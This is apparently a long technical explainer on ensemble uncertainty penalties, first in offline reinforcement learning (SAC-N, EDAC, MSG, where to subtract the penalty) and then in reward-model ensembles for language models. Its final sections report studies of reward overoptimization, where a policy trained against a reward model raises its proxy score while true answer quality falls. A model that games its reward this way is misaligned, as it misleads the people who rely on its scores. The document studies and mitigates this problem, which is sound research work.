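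With several action dimensions, one poorly covered direction is enough. Scale every critic's gradient to length 1, and let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two gradients, where 1 means that they point the same way. If the values are locally linear, An and colleagues prove that there is a direction in which a step of length d produces a variance of at most

(1/D) · ((N − 1)/N) · d²ε,

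where D is the number of action dimensions. With three dimensions, 500 critics and ε = 0.03, a step of length 1 gives a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Even the 3.04 deviations that correspond to 500 members then subtract only about 0.3.

On the hopper, SAC-N performed better when the lowest cosine similarity was lower. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because a larger N gives more pairs to compare, which tends to reduce the lowest similarity. EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) is a better test because it changes the gradients directly.

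EDAC keeps SAC-N's minimum and adds a term to the critics' loss. The term is a weight η times the sum of the cosine similarities between pairs of the critics' gradients at recorded actions, divided by N − 1. It increases the critics' total variance over all directions. Increasing the variance in the direction where it is smallest would be ideal but takes a lot of computation. EDAC used 10 critics for the half-cheetah and the walker and 50 for the hopper, and its average score was similar to SAC-N's.

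An and colleagues varied η on the hopper with N fixed at 50.

| Source of the data | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Partly trained policy | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Partly trained policy's training history | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 20.6 |

The increase from 7.3 to over 100 on the partly trained policy's data is strong evidence that varied gradients matter, since N and the data stay the same. But the term also adds pessimism, sometimes too much. On data from a random policy, any positive η hurt performance, probably because that data already covers the actions broadly.

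Pushing the critics' gradients apart, as EDAC does, works better than pushing their values apart. An and colleagues compared EDAC on the walker's expert data with a term that rewarded variance in the values. With that term at its highest weight, the critics' standard deviation was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the policy's unscaled return was 368. With EDAC, the deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236. The penalty can steer the policy back to the data only if it is much smaller for recorded actions than for others.

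EDAC also outperformed SAC-N on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, scoring 52.1 to SAC-N's 9.5 with only 5,000 recorded steps from human demonstrations. CQL scored 35.2 in the rerun and 55.8 in its original paper, so whether EDAC beat CQL on this task depends on which figure is right.

### Larger batches instead of more critics

*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) later reduced N without a diversity term by training SAC-N on batches of 10,000 recorded steps instead of 256. The learning rate was multiplied by about 6, roughly the square root of the increase in batch size. Raising the learning rate without enlarging the batches did not work.

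| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC | Critics with large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Walker | 20 or 100 | 10 | 4 to 30 |
| Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 | 20 to 50 |

The average over the same 18 datasets was 86.4, slightly above SAC-N and EDAC. Training took an average of 50 minutes to reach its final level, compared with 167 for SAC-N and 184 for EDAC, although EDAC was slightly faster on the hopper data from a partly trained policy. Those times come from repeated tests in the simulator.

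Nikulin and colleagues traced the effect to the speed of training. The critics' standard deviation on recorded actions soon levels off, but on random actions it keeps growing for a long time. Training with large batches reaches a given ratio between the two sooner. Ordinary SAC-N with the same number of critics reached a similar ratio when trained for 10 million steps. The amount of pessimism under the minimum rule therefore depends on when training stops as well as on N.

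On data from partly trained hopper policies, large batches were not enough even with 50 critics. Nikulin and colleagues also had to add layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each critic, and then 25 critics were enough. On the equivalent half-cheetah data, the same change made the policy too cautious and lowered its score by almost 10 points. Converting each N to k makes the hopper results comparable.

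| Method on the hopper's partly trained data | Critics | c(N) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 500 | 3.04 | 100.3 |
| EDAC with η = 0 | 50 | 2.25 | 7.3 |
| EDAC with η = 1 | 50 | 2.25 | 101.6 |
| Large batches and layer normalization | 25 | 1.97 | 100.7 |

Three methods reach nearly the same score with nominal values of k from 1.97 to 3.04, while a nominal value of 2.25 can either fail or succeed. The penalty is c(N) times the disagreement. The diversity term, the batch size and layer normalization all change the disagreement, so a k obtained from one method's N will be wrong for another method, even on the same robot and data.

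## Where in reinforcement learning the penalty is subtracted

A critic's training targets include its own predictions for the next state, so a penalty subtracted in those targets also lowers the value of every earlier step. A penalty subtracted in the policy's objective applies only once, when the policy compares actions. The total subtracted can therefore differ greatly between the two methods, even with the same k.

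### The Bellman target and three places for the penalty

One hospital record holds Monday's readings s, the dose a, the reward r and Tuesday's readings s′. The training target for the value of Monday's dose, known as the Bellman target, is

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the dose that the current policy would give on Tuesday. The record supplies r and s′, but a′ comes from the policy, and perhaps no physician ever gave that dose to such a patient. An unsupported prediction for Tuesday then becomes part of the target for a dose that the records cover well.

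Researchers subtract the penalty in one of three places:

- In a target that all critics share. The program combines the critics' values for Tuesday into one cautious number, such as the minimum or the mean minus k standard deviations, and trains every critic on it. The policy usually maximises the same cautious score. SAC-N works this way.
- Only in the policy's objective. Each critic computes its own target from its own value for Tuesday, with no penalty. The program subtracts k standard deviations from the mean when it trains the policy. Prudencio and colleagues give an objective of this form for uncertainty-based offline methods in general.
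- In the reward for a simulated step, when the program learns from an ensemble of dynamics models.

Suppose Monday's reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and five critics value Tuesday's dose at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11. Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 2 (dividing by N). With k = 1, the shared target is 1 + 0.9 × (8 − 2) = 6.4 for every critic. If each critic uses its own target instead, the critics learn 5.5, 7.3, 8.2, 9.1 and 10.9 for Monday's dose. Their mean is then 8.2 and their standard deviation 1.8, so the policy's score is 8.2 − 1.8 = 6.4. The two placements give the same result after one uncertain step but differ once errors from several steps combine.

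### How penalties add up over time

With a discount factor of γ, a constant penalty of c per step adds up to c/(1 − γ) over infinitely many steps. If c = 0.1, the total is 10 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 at 0.9. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the total penalty ten times larger, even if k stays the same. Over a thirty-day stay, the totals are 2.6 at 0.99 and 0.96 at 0.9, respectively.

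A per-step penalty favors ending an episode early. It also counts against long routes through poorly covered states, even if each step is only slightly uncertain. The ranking of options wouldn't change if they all had the same total penalty.

One can take the standard deviation of the critics' estimates of the whole return instead of summing the standard deviations at each step. A critic that overestimates at one step may underestimate at another, so its errors partly cancel. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step.

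| Discount factor | Sum of the deviations | Deviation of the whole return, independent errors | Deviation of the whole return, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.71 | 10 |

If later steps have positive weights in the return, the deviation of the whole return can't exceed the sum of the deviations at each step. For the same k, summing the deviations therefore gives a penalty at least as large, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it can be 14 times as large. The deviation of the whole return is the more direct measure if the goal is a lower bound on the patient's total reward.

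### Penalties on simulated rewards

A penalty subtracted from the reward of each simulated step accumulates, because the critic sums rewards. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for offline learning with dynamics models. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a coefficient times an uncertainty measure from the predicted reward. Each dynamics model in the ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and the measure is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. It therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty and isn't disagreement in the sense used here. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses the largest distance between any two members' predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward, so the policy is penalized once instead of at every step.

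The coefficient in such a method converts units of the state into units of reward, so it isn't a k. Suppose five models' predictions of tomorrow's blood pressure have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. A coefficient of 0.025 points of reward per mmHg gives a penalty of 0.1. If the hospital switched to kilopascals, the coefficient would have to be 7.5 times larger to give the same penalty. Disagreement about the next state also doesn't show whether the difference matters to the patient. Evaluating the policy separately in each dynamics model and taking the standard deviation of the returns would avoid both problems, but would require one evaluation per model.

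### How a shared target can turn a penalty into a bonus

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two placements for critics in theory, using the same wide networks that earlier gave the exact formula for disagreement. In that formula, a bracket contained what remains of a member's random starting point after training. Let e list these remainders for the policy's next actions, and let C contain the weights that each next action's value puts on the recorded targets. The sum B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries a change at one step back to all earlier ones. After many rounds of training, the total penalties are

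own targets: k · √E[(Be)²],

shared target: k · B · √E[e²],

where E averages over members, and squares and roots apply to each entry. The theorem is for k = 1, and other values simply multiply the penalty.

When each critic has its own targets, the method carries each critic's remainders back from later steps to earlier ones, then takes the standard deviation across critics. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the penalty can't become a bonus. When the critics share a target, the method takes the standard deviation first. All critics then fit identical targets, so their disagreement reflects only gaps at the current step, and B carries back the gaps from later steps. If B has negative entries, a penalty at a later step can raise the value of an earlier one.

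Negative weights arise when a network extrapolates. Suppose the records contain doses of 1 and 2 units, and a critic extrapolates along a straight line to the 3 units that the policy selects. Its value at 3 units is twice the target at 2 units minus the target at 1. Suppose also that patients who got 2 units went home the next day, so only the target at 1 unit contains a later value, on which the critics disagree by 2. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shared target at 1 unit falls by 1.8, which raises the value at 3 units by 1.8. If the critics' remaining disagreement at 3 units is 1, the penalised score is 0.8 higher than it would be with no pessimism. With k = 4, it is 3.2 higher. If each critic instead has its own target and the errors are independent, the standard deviation at 3 units is 2.06, so with k = 1 the score falls by 2.06.

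To show that such cases are easy to construct, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear critics. Each had five episodes of five steps, states and actions of 30 random numbers each, random rewards and a discount factor of 0.5. After they discarded runs in which the values would diverge, 221 runs, at least 22% of those left, had a bonus for at least one of their 25 next actions. Because one action was enough for a run to count, and random numbers have little in common with records from a robot or a hospital, the simulations don't show how often the bonus occurs in practice.

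Shared targets do less badly on the other toy task. A point moves along a line towards a reward at the right-hand end, and the data omit the middle third of the line. Uncertainty should be high for any state from which the policy still has to cross the gap, and fairly low for states beyond it. An ensemble of 64 critics, each with its own targets, showed this pattern. Shared targets, with either the minimum or k = 2, gave values close to that ensemble's lower bound.

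Results on the same task also restrict how far the theorem applies. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks towards the limit the theorem assumes, the useful pattern disappeared. With a different scaling of the weights, which lets wide networks learn features from the data, the pattern held at every width. They suspect feature learning explains the difference. If so, the theorem describes a possible failure of shared targets but doesn't fully explain why giving each network its own targets works in ordinary networks.

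### MSG, with a separate target for every critic

Ghasemipour and colleagues used this result to build Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). Each critic is a separate network that gets its targets from its own delayed copy. The policy maximises the critics' mean minus k standard deviations, where k is usually 4 or 8 and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by N, the number of critics. The paper's main formula adds the standard deviation times a negative coefficient. Its pseudocode subtracts the standard deviation times the coefficient, so using the same negative number there would reward disagreement.

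MSG can also include a regularizer borrowed from CQL. It takes the critic's average value for the policy's actions, subtracts its average value for recorded actions, and adds the difference, multiplied by a weight α, to that critic's loss. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the regularizer could be necessary when the data is narrow, such as recordings of an expert only, where the ensemble has no examples of poor actions to learn from. They found it could also be necessary for robots whose small errors quickly grow, such as the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker.

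*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) shows the problem with narrow data. In one experiment, a policy learned from expert recordings of the hopper by minimising the standard deviation of 4 or 10 critics. The values stayed stable, but the policy strayed from the expert's actions and performed poorly. Levine and colleagues concluded in 2020 that methods relying purely on uncertainty did worse than methods that keep the policy near the data. They argued that offline learning needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than exploration does, because it uses them directly to judge how far to trust the critic.

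MSG's strongest results come from AntMaze, a D4RL benchmark in which a four-legged robot must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The data contain walks between other places, so the policy has to join pieces of many routes. The only reward comes at the goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that reach it. The table compares MSG with the published scores of CQL and of IQL, which trains its critic only on recorded actions. "Random goals" marks data from walks between random places.

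| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members | k and α with 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 4 and 0.5 |
| Small, random goals | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 4 and 1.0 |
| Medium | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 4 and 0.5 |
| Medium, random goals | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 4 and 0.5 |
| Large | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 | 8 and 0 |
| Large, random goals | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 | 8 and 0.1 |

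Averaged over the six datasets, MSG scored 83.6 with 64 members and 74.4 with 4, against 63.0 for IQL and 50.6 for CQL. MSG's scores are the best of eight combinations of k and α, judged in the simulator. Five of the six best settings with 64 members used the regularizer, so MSG's results aren't due only to giving each member its own targets. But in the large maze with the biggest gain, the best α was 0, which means no regularizer.

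On the walking robots, MSG was only competitive with earlier methods, and Ghasemipour and colleagues found CQL less sensitive to its settings than MSG on the hopper and walker. On another set of simulated robots, MSG matched or beat the best earlier methods on every task except a running humanoid, and its networks were about a sixtieth the size of theirs.

### The tests of shared targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues isolated the effect of where the penalty is subtracted by changing two lines of MSG's code so that all critics shared one target. They computed this target as either the mean minus k standard deviations or the minimum, with ensembles of 4 and 64 critics.

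In AntMaze, both shared targets failed completely at both ensemble sizes. On the walking robots with 4 members, the shared mean minus k standard deviations did worse than a single critic with no ensemble. The paper is inconsistent about how the shared minimum did with 4 members. The main text puts it on par with MSG, but the appendix puts it far below MSG and level with a single critic. With 64 members, the shared minimum's performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 walking-robot datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

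These tests ran each setting only twice. They also seem to have used the same values of k, 4 and 8, for the shared mean minus k deviations as for MSG. Under a shared target that penalty recurs at every step, so the comparison may show that k was too large for this placement, not that the placement is wrong. The shared minimum had a similar problem on the walking robots, where neither 4 nor 64 critics matches the number that An and colleagues chose for any of the three robots.

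The three designs with shared weights, which were unreliable in the mazes, also gave each member its own targets. They may have failed because every update to one critic also changes the others, so the members can't fit their own targets freely. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the batch ensemble did best of the three on the walking robots when each ensemble had 4 members.

### Why SAC-N succeeds with a shared minimum

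SAC-N's only safeguard was the shared minimum, yet it beat CQL on the walking robots. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) independently reimplemented ten offline methods and ran them on four groups of D4RL tasks.

| Tasks | SAC-N | EDAC | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 83.5 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| Maze2D | 141.3 | 82.6 | 121.9 |
| AntMaze | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
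| Simulated hand | 12.4 | 18.8 | 59.4 |

In a separate codebase, SAC-N and EDAC, which both use a shared minimum, scored exactly 0 on all six AntMaze datasets, which confirms the failure. The replication was uneven on the walking robots. On data from a partly trained hopper policy, SAC-N scored only 40.8, while An and colleagues had reported 100.3.

The Maze2D results show that a shared minimum can work in mazes where the policy again has to join pieces of recorded routes. The task is to move a ball to a goal. SAC-N scored highest of all ten methods, and it scored higher than MSG with 64 members in each of the three mazes, by 131 to 101, 89 to 57 and 205 to 159. The implementations differ, so these margins are only a rough guide. AntMaze adds a robot with eight joints to control. Since one poorly covered direction of action is enough to mislead the critics, more joints may make the minimum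 less reliable.

The regularizer doesn't explain the difference either. In MSG's tests, shared targets failed in AntMaze even with the regularizer available, while MSG did well in one large maze without it. Ensemble size may explain part of the difference on the walking robots, but raising it from 4 to 64 didn't help in AntMaze.

A score of 0 could mean that shared targets are too optimistic or too pessimistic. The theorem shows that they can be too optimistic. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* that they are too pessimistic in AntMaze, so the policy avoids unfamiliar actions that it needs.

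Subtracting a penalty at every step can plausibly make a policy too pessimistic. Ghasemipour and colleagues rescaled the AntMaze rewards to −2 for every step and 2 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, never reaching the goal is worth −200 and reaching it on the 300th step is worth about −190, an advantage of about 10 points. If the critics disagree by 0.1 at each step of this route and not at all about standing still, the penalties summed step by step come to 9.5 with k = 1, nearly the whole advantage. With k = 2, standing still scores higher. If each critic instead learns from its own targets and the errors are independent from step to step, the standard deviation of the whole return is 0.71, so even k = 8 subtracts only 5.7.

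This would also explain why MSG can use such a large k. But the same arithmetic applies to Maze2D, so this explanation accounts for SAC-N's success there only if the critics disagree less about the ball's steps than about the robot's. We could tell whether optimism or pessimism is to blame from the values logged in failed AntMaze runs, because optimism would push them above −190 and pessimism would push them towards or below −200.

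### Which placement later methods use

Wen and colleagues chose where to subtract the penalty according to the task. Their method, which trains offline and then continues with online trials, uses ten critics throughout. It trains them towards a shared minimum for the walking robots and towards their own targets for AntMaze. Before any online trials, it averaged 77.1 in AntMaze, compared with 59.0 for IQL. Its policy maximised the critics' mean minus one standard deviation in the small and medium mazes, and their minimum in the large ones. So critics with their own targets don't always need a k as large as MSG's 4 or 8. However, the method has other safeguards, including a term that imitates recorded actions and a second penalty within the critics' training. This penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy proposes in slightly altered states by a set number of standard deviations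 (calculated by dividing by N).

A shared minimum remains common in newer work on the walking robots. The rank-one critic of Nguyen and colleagues uses one, and so does the method in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025). That paper also tested a version whose target is the mean minus one standard deviation, calculated with N − 1 in the denominator. This version omitted the term that pushes the critics' gradients apart, so it differs from the version with the minimum in two ways. Both versions use the same target for every critic.

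The evidence so far supports choosing between shared minimums and separate targets for each ensemble member based on the task. Shared minimums work well on the walking robots and in Maze2D with a carefully chosen N. In AntMaze, they failed in two separate implementations, and separate targets succeeded in two.

### Choosing a placement and recognising a wrong one

1. Work out the lowest and highest possible values from the rewards and the discount factor. For the rescaled AntMaze rewards these are −200 and 2.
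2. If the policy learns from a dynamics model, start with a penalty on the simulated reward. Otherwise, start with a shared minimum for data that mostly repeat one kind of behaviour, and with own targets for long tasks with rare rewards. Own targets need separate networks.
3. If the penalty recurs at every step, divide its typical size by 1 − γ and compare the result with the difference in value between a good and a bad course of action. If the penalty is larger, lower the coefficient or switch to own targets.
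4. Try the other placement too, since the change takes only a few lines of code. Tune k or N again for each, because a k that suits own targets can be far too large for a shared one.
5. With own targets, add a regularizer if the data are narrow. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest starting with k at 4, 8 or higher, then finding a suitable α, and only then trying a smaller k.
6. During training, log the critics' mean and disagreement on recorded actions and on the policy's actions.

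The logs can reveal several kinds of failure.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Values rise above the highest possible value | The penalty is too small, or a shared target has turned it into a bonus | Raise k or N; if values rise further under a shared target, use own targets |
| Values fall below the lowest possible value | Penalties are accumulating over time | Lower k or N, or use own targets |
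| The policy stands still or ends episodes early | Penalties along the route outweigh a distant reward | Use own targets, or lower the penalty per step |
| Values look reasonable, but the policy leaves the recorded actions and does badly | The data are too narrow for disagreement to mark bad actions | Add a regularizer that favours recorded actions |

Under a shared minimum, values can diverge upward or downward, as they did for the rank-one critic with too few or too many members. *RORL* (2022) is an offline method with ten critics and a penalty on actions outside the data. On some datasets, it starts with a large penalty coefficient and lowers it during training, because too strong a penalty can make all values negative. On hopper data from an expert, the coefficient falls from 4 to 1.

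A hospital could use its training logs alone to check whether its critics' values fall within the possible range. But detecting a policy that does badly even though its values look reasonable requires trying the policy or having a trustworthy simulator.

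## Applying the penalty to reward models for language models

A reward model scores a finished text once, so the penalty applies once to each patient's letter that the hospital's program drafts and doesn't add up over many steps, as it can for a critic. But scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so the spread or the minimum of several members' scores can be meaningless. The members also usually start from the same pretrained language model, which makes them more alike than critics that start from random weights.

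### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person preferred. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

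There are two common ways to use the trained reward model. One is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but the computation required grows with n. The KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

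The other way is to train the language model itself, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, where β is the KL coefficient. The ideal solution, which Zhai and colleagues derive, multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its probability relative to the other answers by about 22,000. A larger β reduces this effect, but it also reduces the effect of correct scores.

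In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a way to measure this that is less expensive than human labeling. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of human raters and labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model. After a language model is optimized against the smaller model, the gold model scores its answers.

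### Centring the scores

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so each ensemble member can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its fit to the data. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 5, and another scores them −1 and 1. Both give an 88% chance that people prefer the second answer, so they agree completely about the comparison, but the standard deviation of their scores (dividing by N) is 2 for each answer.

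The constants can also hide real disagreement. In this example, the same two members score a third draft of a patient's letter, and only the second member scores it above draft A. Each centred score is the member's score for a draft minus its score for draft A.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, raw score | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Member 2, raw score | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Disagreement, raw | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
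| Minimum, raw | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Member 1, centred | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2, centred | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Disagreement, centred | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum, centred | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With raw scores, draft C has the lowest disagreement and wins under the minimum rule, although it is the only draft on which the members really disagree. With centred scores, the minimum rule picks draft B. The plain mean picks draft C either way, because the constants shift every draft's mean by the same amount.

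Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, centre the scores during training by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, with a weight of 0.01. For the member with scores 3 and 5, this gives a penalty of 0.01 × 8² = 0.64. Shifting both scores down by 4, to −1 and 1, reduces the penalty to zero and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. The printed formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, so the penalty's sign should be reversed.

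Already trained members can be centred with a subtraction:

1. For each prompt, sample several reference answers from the starting model.
2. Score them with every member and compute each member's average for that prompt.
3. Subtract a member's average from all its scores for the prompt.
4. Only then compute the standard deviation, the variance or the minimum.

For best-of-n selection, the n candidates can serve as the reference answers. A single reference answer is enough in principle, but it adds noise. If the members' errors are independent between answers and equally large, centring on one answer makes the disagreement √2 (about 1.41) times as large, while centring on the average of 16 answers makes it only 1.03 times as large. The coefficient k should therefore be tuned after the centring method is chosen.

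Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have a fixed zero, so their scores don't need centring.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer in 82.9% of RewardBench comparisons. The mean of five such models reached 84.8%, but their minimum reached only 82.4%. The minimum may have done worse because its formula uses raw scores, without centring them. If the members' constants differ widely, the same member gives the lowest score to both answers in a pair, and the minimum just reproduces that member's choice.

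### The first test against overoptimization

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles as protection against overoptimization in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In the main experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

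The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained language model and all the training data, and differed only in the random weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues compared the mean of the members' rewards, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance (computed by dividing by N). They don't describe centring the rewards, so the variance they penalised may partly reflect constant offsets between members.

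The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours to generate and score. The same answers can be used to estimate the results for every smaller n. If we rank a prompt's N answers from lowest to highest by the reward model's score, the i-th answer has probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of scoring highest in a random subset of n, where C counts combinations. For four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score without generating more answers.

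With 44-million-parameter members and clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%, or 70% according to the abstract. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, and under the mean it declined only with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in policy training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 to either rule was enough to prevent it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

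The win rates help separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. They compare each ensemble's answers with those from single reward models, with λ = 0.5 and 25% of the labels reversed.

| Size of each member | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | Policy training, mean | Policy training, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
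| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the larger ensemble members, averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain in best-of-n selection. In policy training, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points to the win rate from averaging alone. Win rates vary by 3 to 4 points (one standard deviation) depending on which single model is the opponent, so the penalty probably helps, but by an uncertain amount.

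### How much the coefficient mattered

Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection, and they used λ = 0.1 in one analysis of policy training. They report that most of the reasonable values they tried worked well, so λ may not need tuning. Their evidence comes from one dataset, one family of models and ensemble members that all trained in the same way.

Label noise also changes the effect of a given λ. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a clearly better answer wins only 75% of the recorded comparisons. A model that fits those frequencies exactly separates two answers by at most ln 3, or 1.1 points. Clean labels from a gold model impose no such limit. Coste and colleagues measured much higher variance among the ensemble members when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the same λ therefore subtracts a larger penalty from scores that are closer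 together.

When the policy was trained against the ensemble's mean, the variance among members almost tripled with clean labels and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with noisy ones. With noisy labels and λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%, so the penalty kept the policy near answers on which the members agreed. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference to the gold score, but adding a fifth made little.

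Low loss on held-out comparisons didn't mean a reward model was safe from overoptimization. Among the five single models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

A bad answer can still get a high gold score, because the gold model is itself a reward model and can fail to penalize the same kinds of mistakes as the smaller ones. Coste and colleagues print sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty writes more varied text, but places the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south.

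### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether members that share a pretrained model are varied enough. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue replies, and factually correct summaries of news articles.

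The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models' differences appeared when one model chose the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. Unselected summaries scored 0.67 on average.

| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score | Gain over an unselected summary |
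|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Models with different pretraining removed 24% of the apparent gain, compared with 11% for models with the same pretraining. An ensemble with shared pretraining therefore reveals less than half as much of the overestimate as a more varied one. The true overestimate may be larger, because all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons. The gap persisted as the models grew.

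Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, either with different pretraining seeds or with one pretrained model and different fine-tuning seeds. They compared the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation (k = 1). They don't say whether they divided by N or N − 1 when computing the standard deviation. If they used N − 1, their penalty corresponds to k = 1.12 with division by N. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger evaluator model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting model, for best-of-64 on the Reddit summaries and best-of-32 on the dialogues.

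| Task and size of each member | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, k = 0 | Fine-tuning seeds, k = 1 | Pretraining seeds, k = 0 | Pretraining seeds, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

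Different pretraining helped in every row. With the middle size included, the plain mean beat the penalty with k = 1 in nine of twelve comparisons. The three exceptions were all on summaries with the two smaller sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance matters more in those cases.

### When the KL penalty is weak

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient. A low coefficient allows strong optimization. These are the average evaluator scores for dialogues when each ensemble member has 220 million parameters.

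| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, k = 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, k = 1 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, k = 0 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, k = 1 | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every reward in the table led to overoptimization when the coefficient fell from 0.05 to 0.025. Varying the pretraining seed reduced it far more than the penalty did. Setting k = 1 slightly raised the score at 0.025 for fine-tuning seeds but greatly lowered it for pretraining seeds. The penalty can't be too strong in the usual sense here, since a more cautious reward lowered the score by only 0.17 points at a coefficient of 0.1. More likely, k = 1 steered the policy towards answers whose rewards the members all overestimated by similar amounts. Each result comes from a single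 training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

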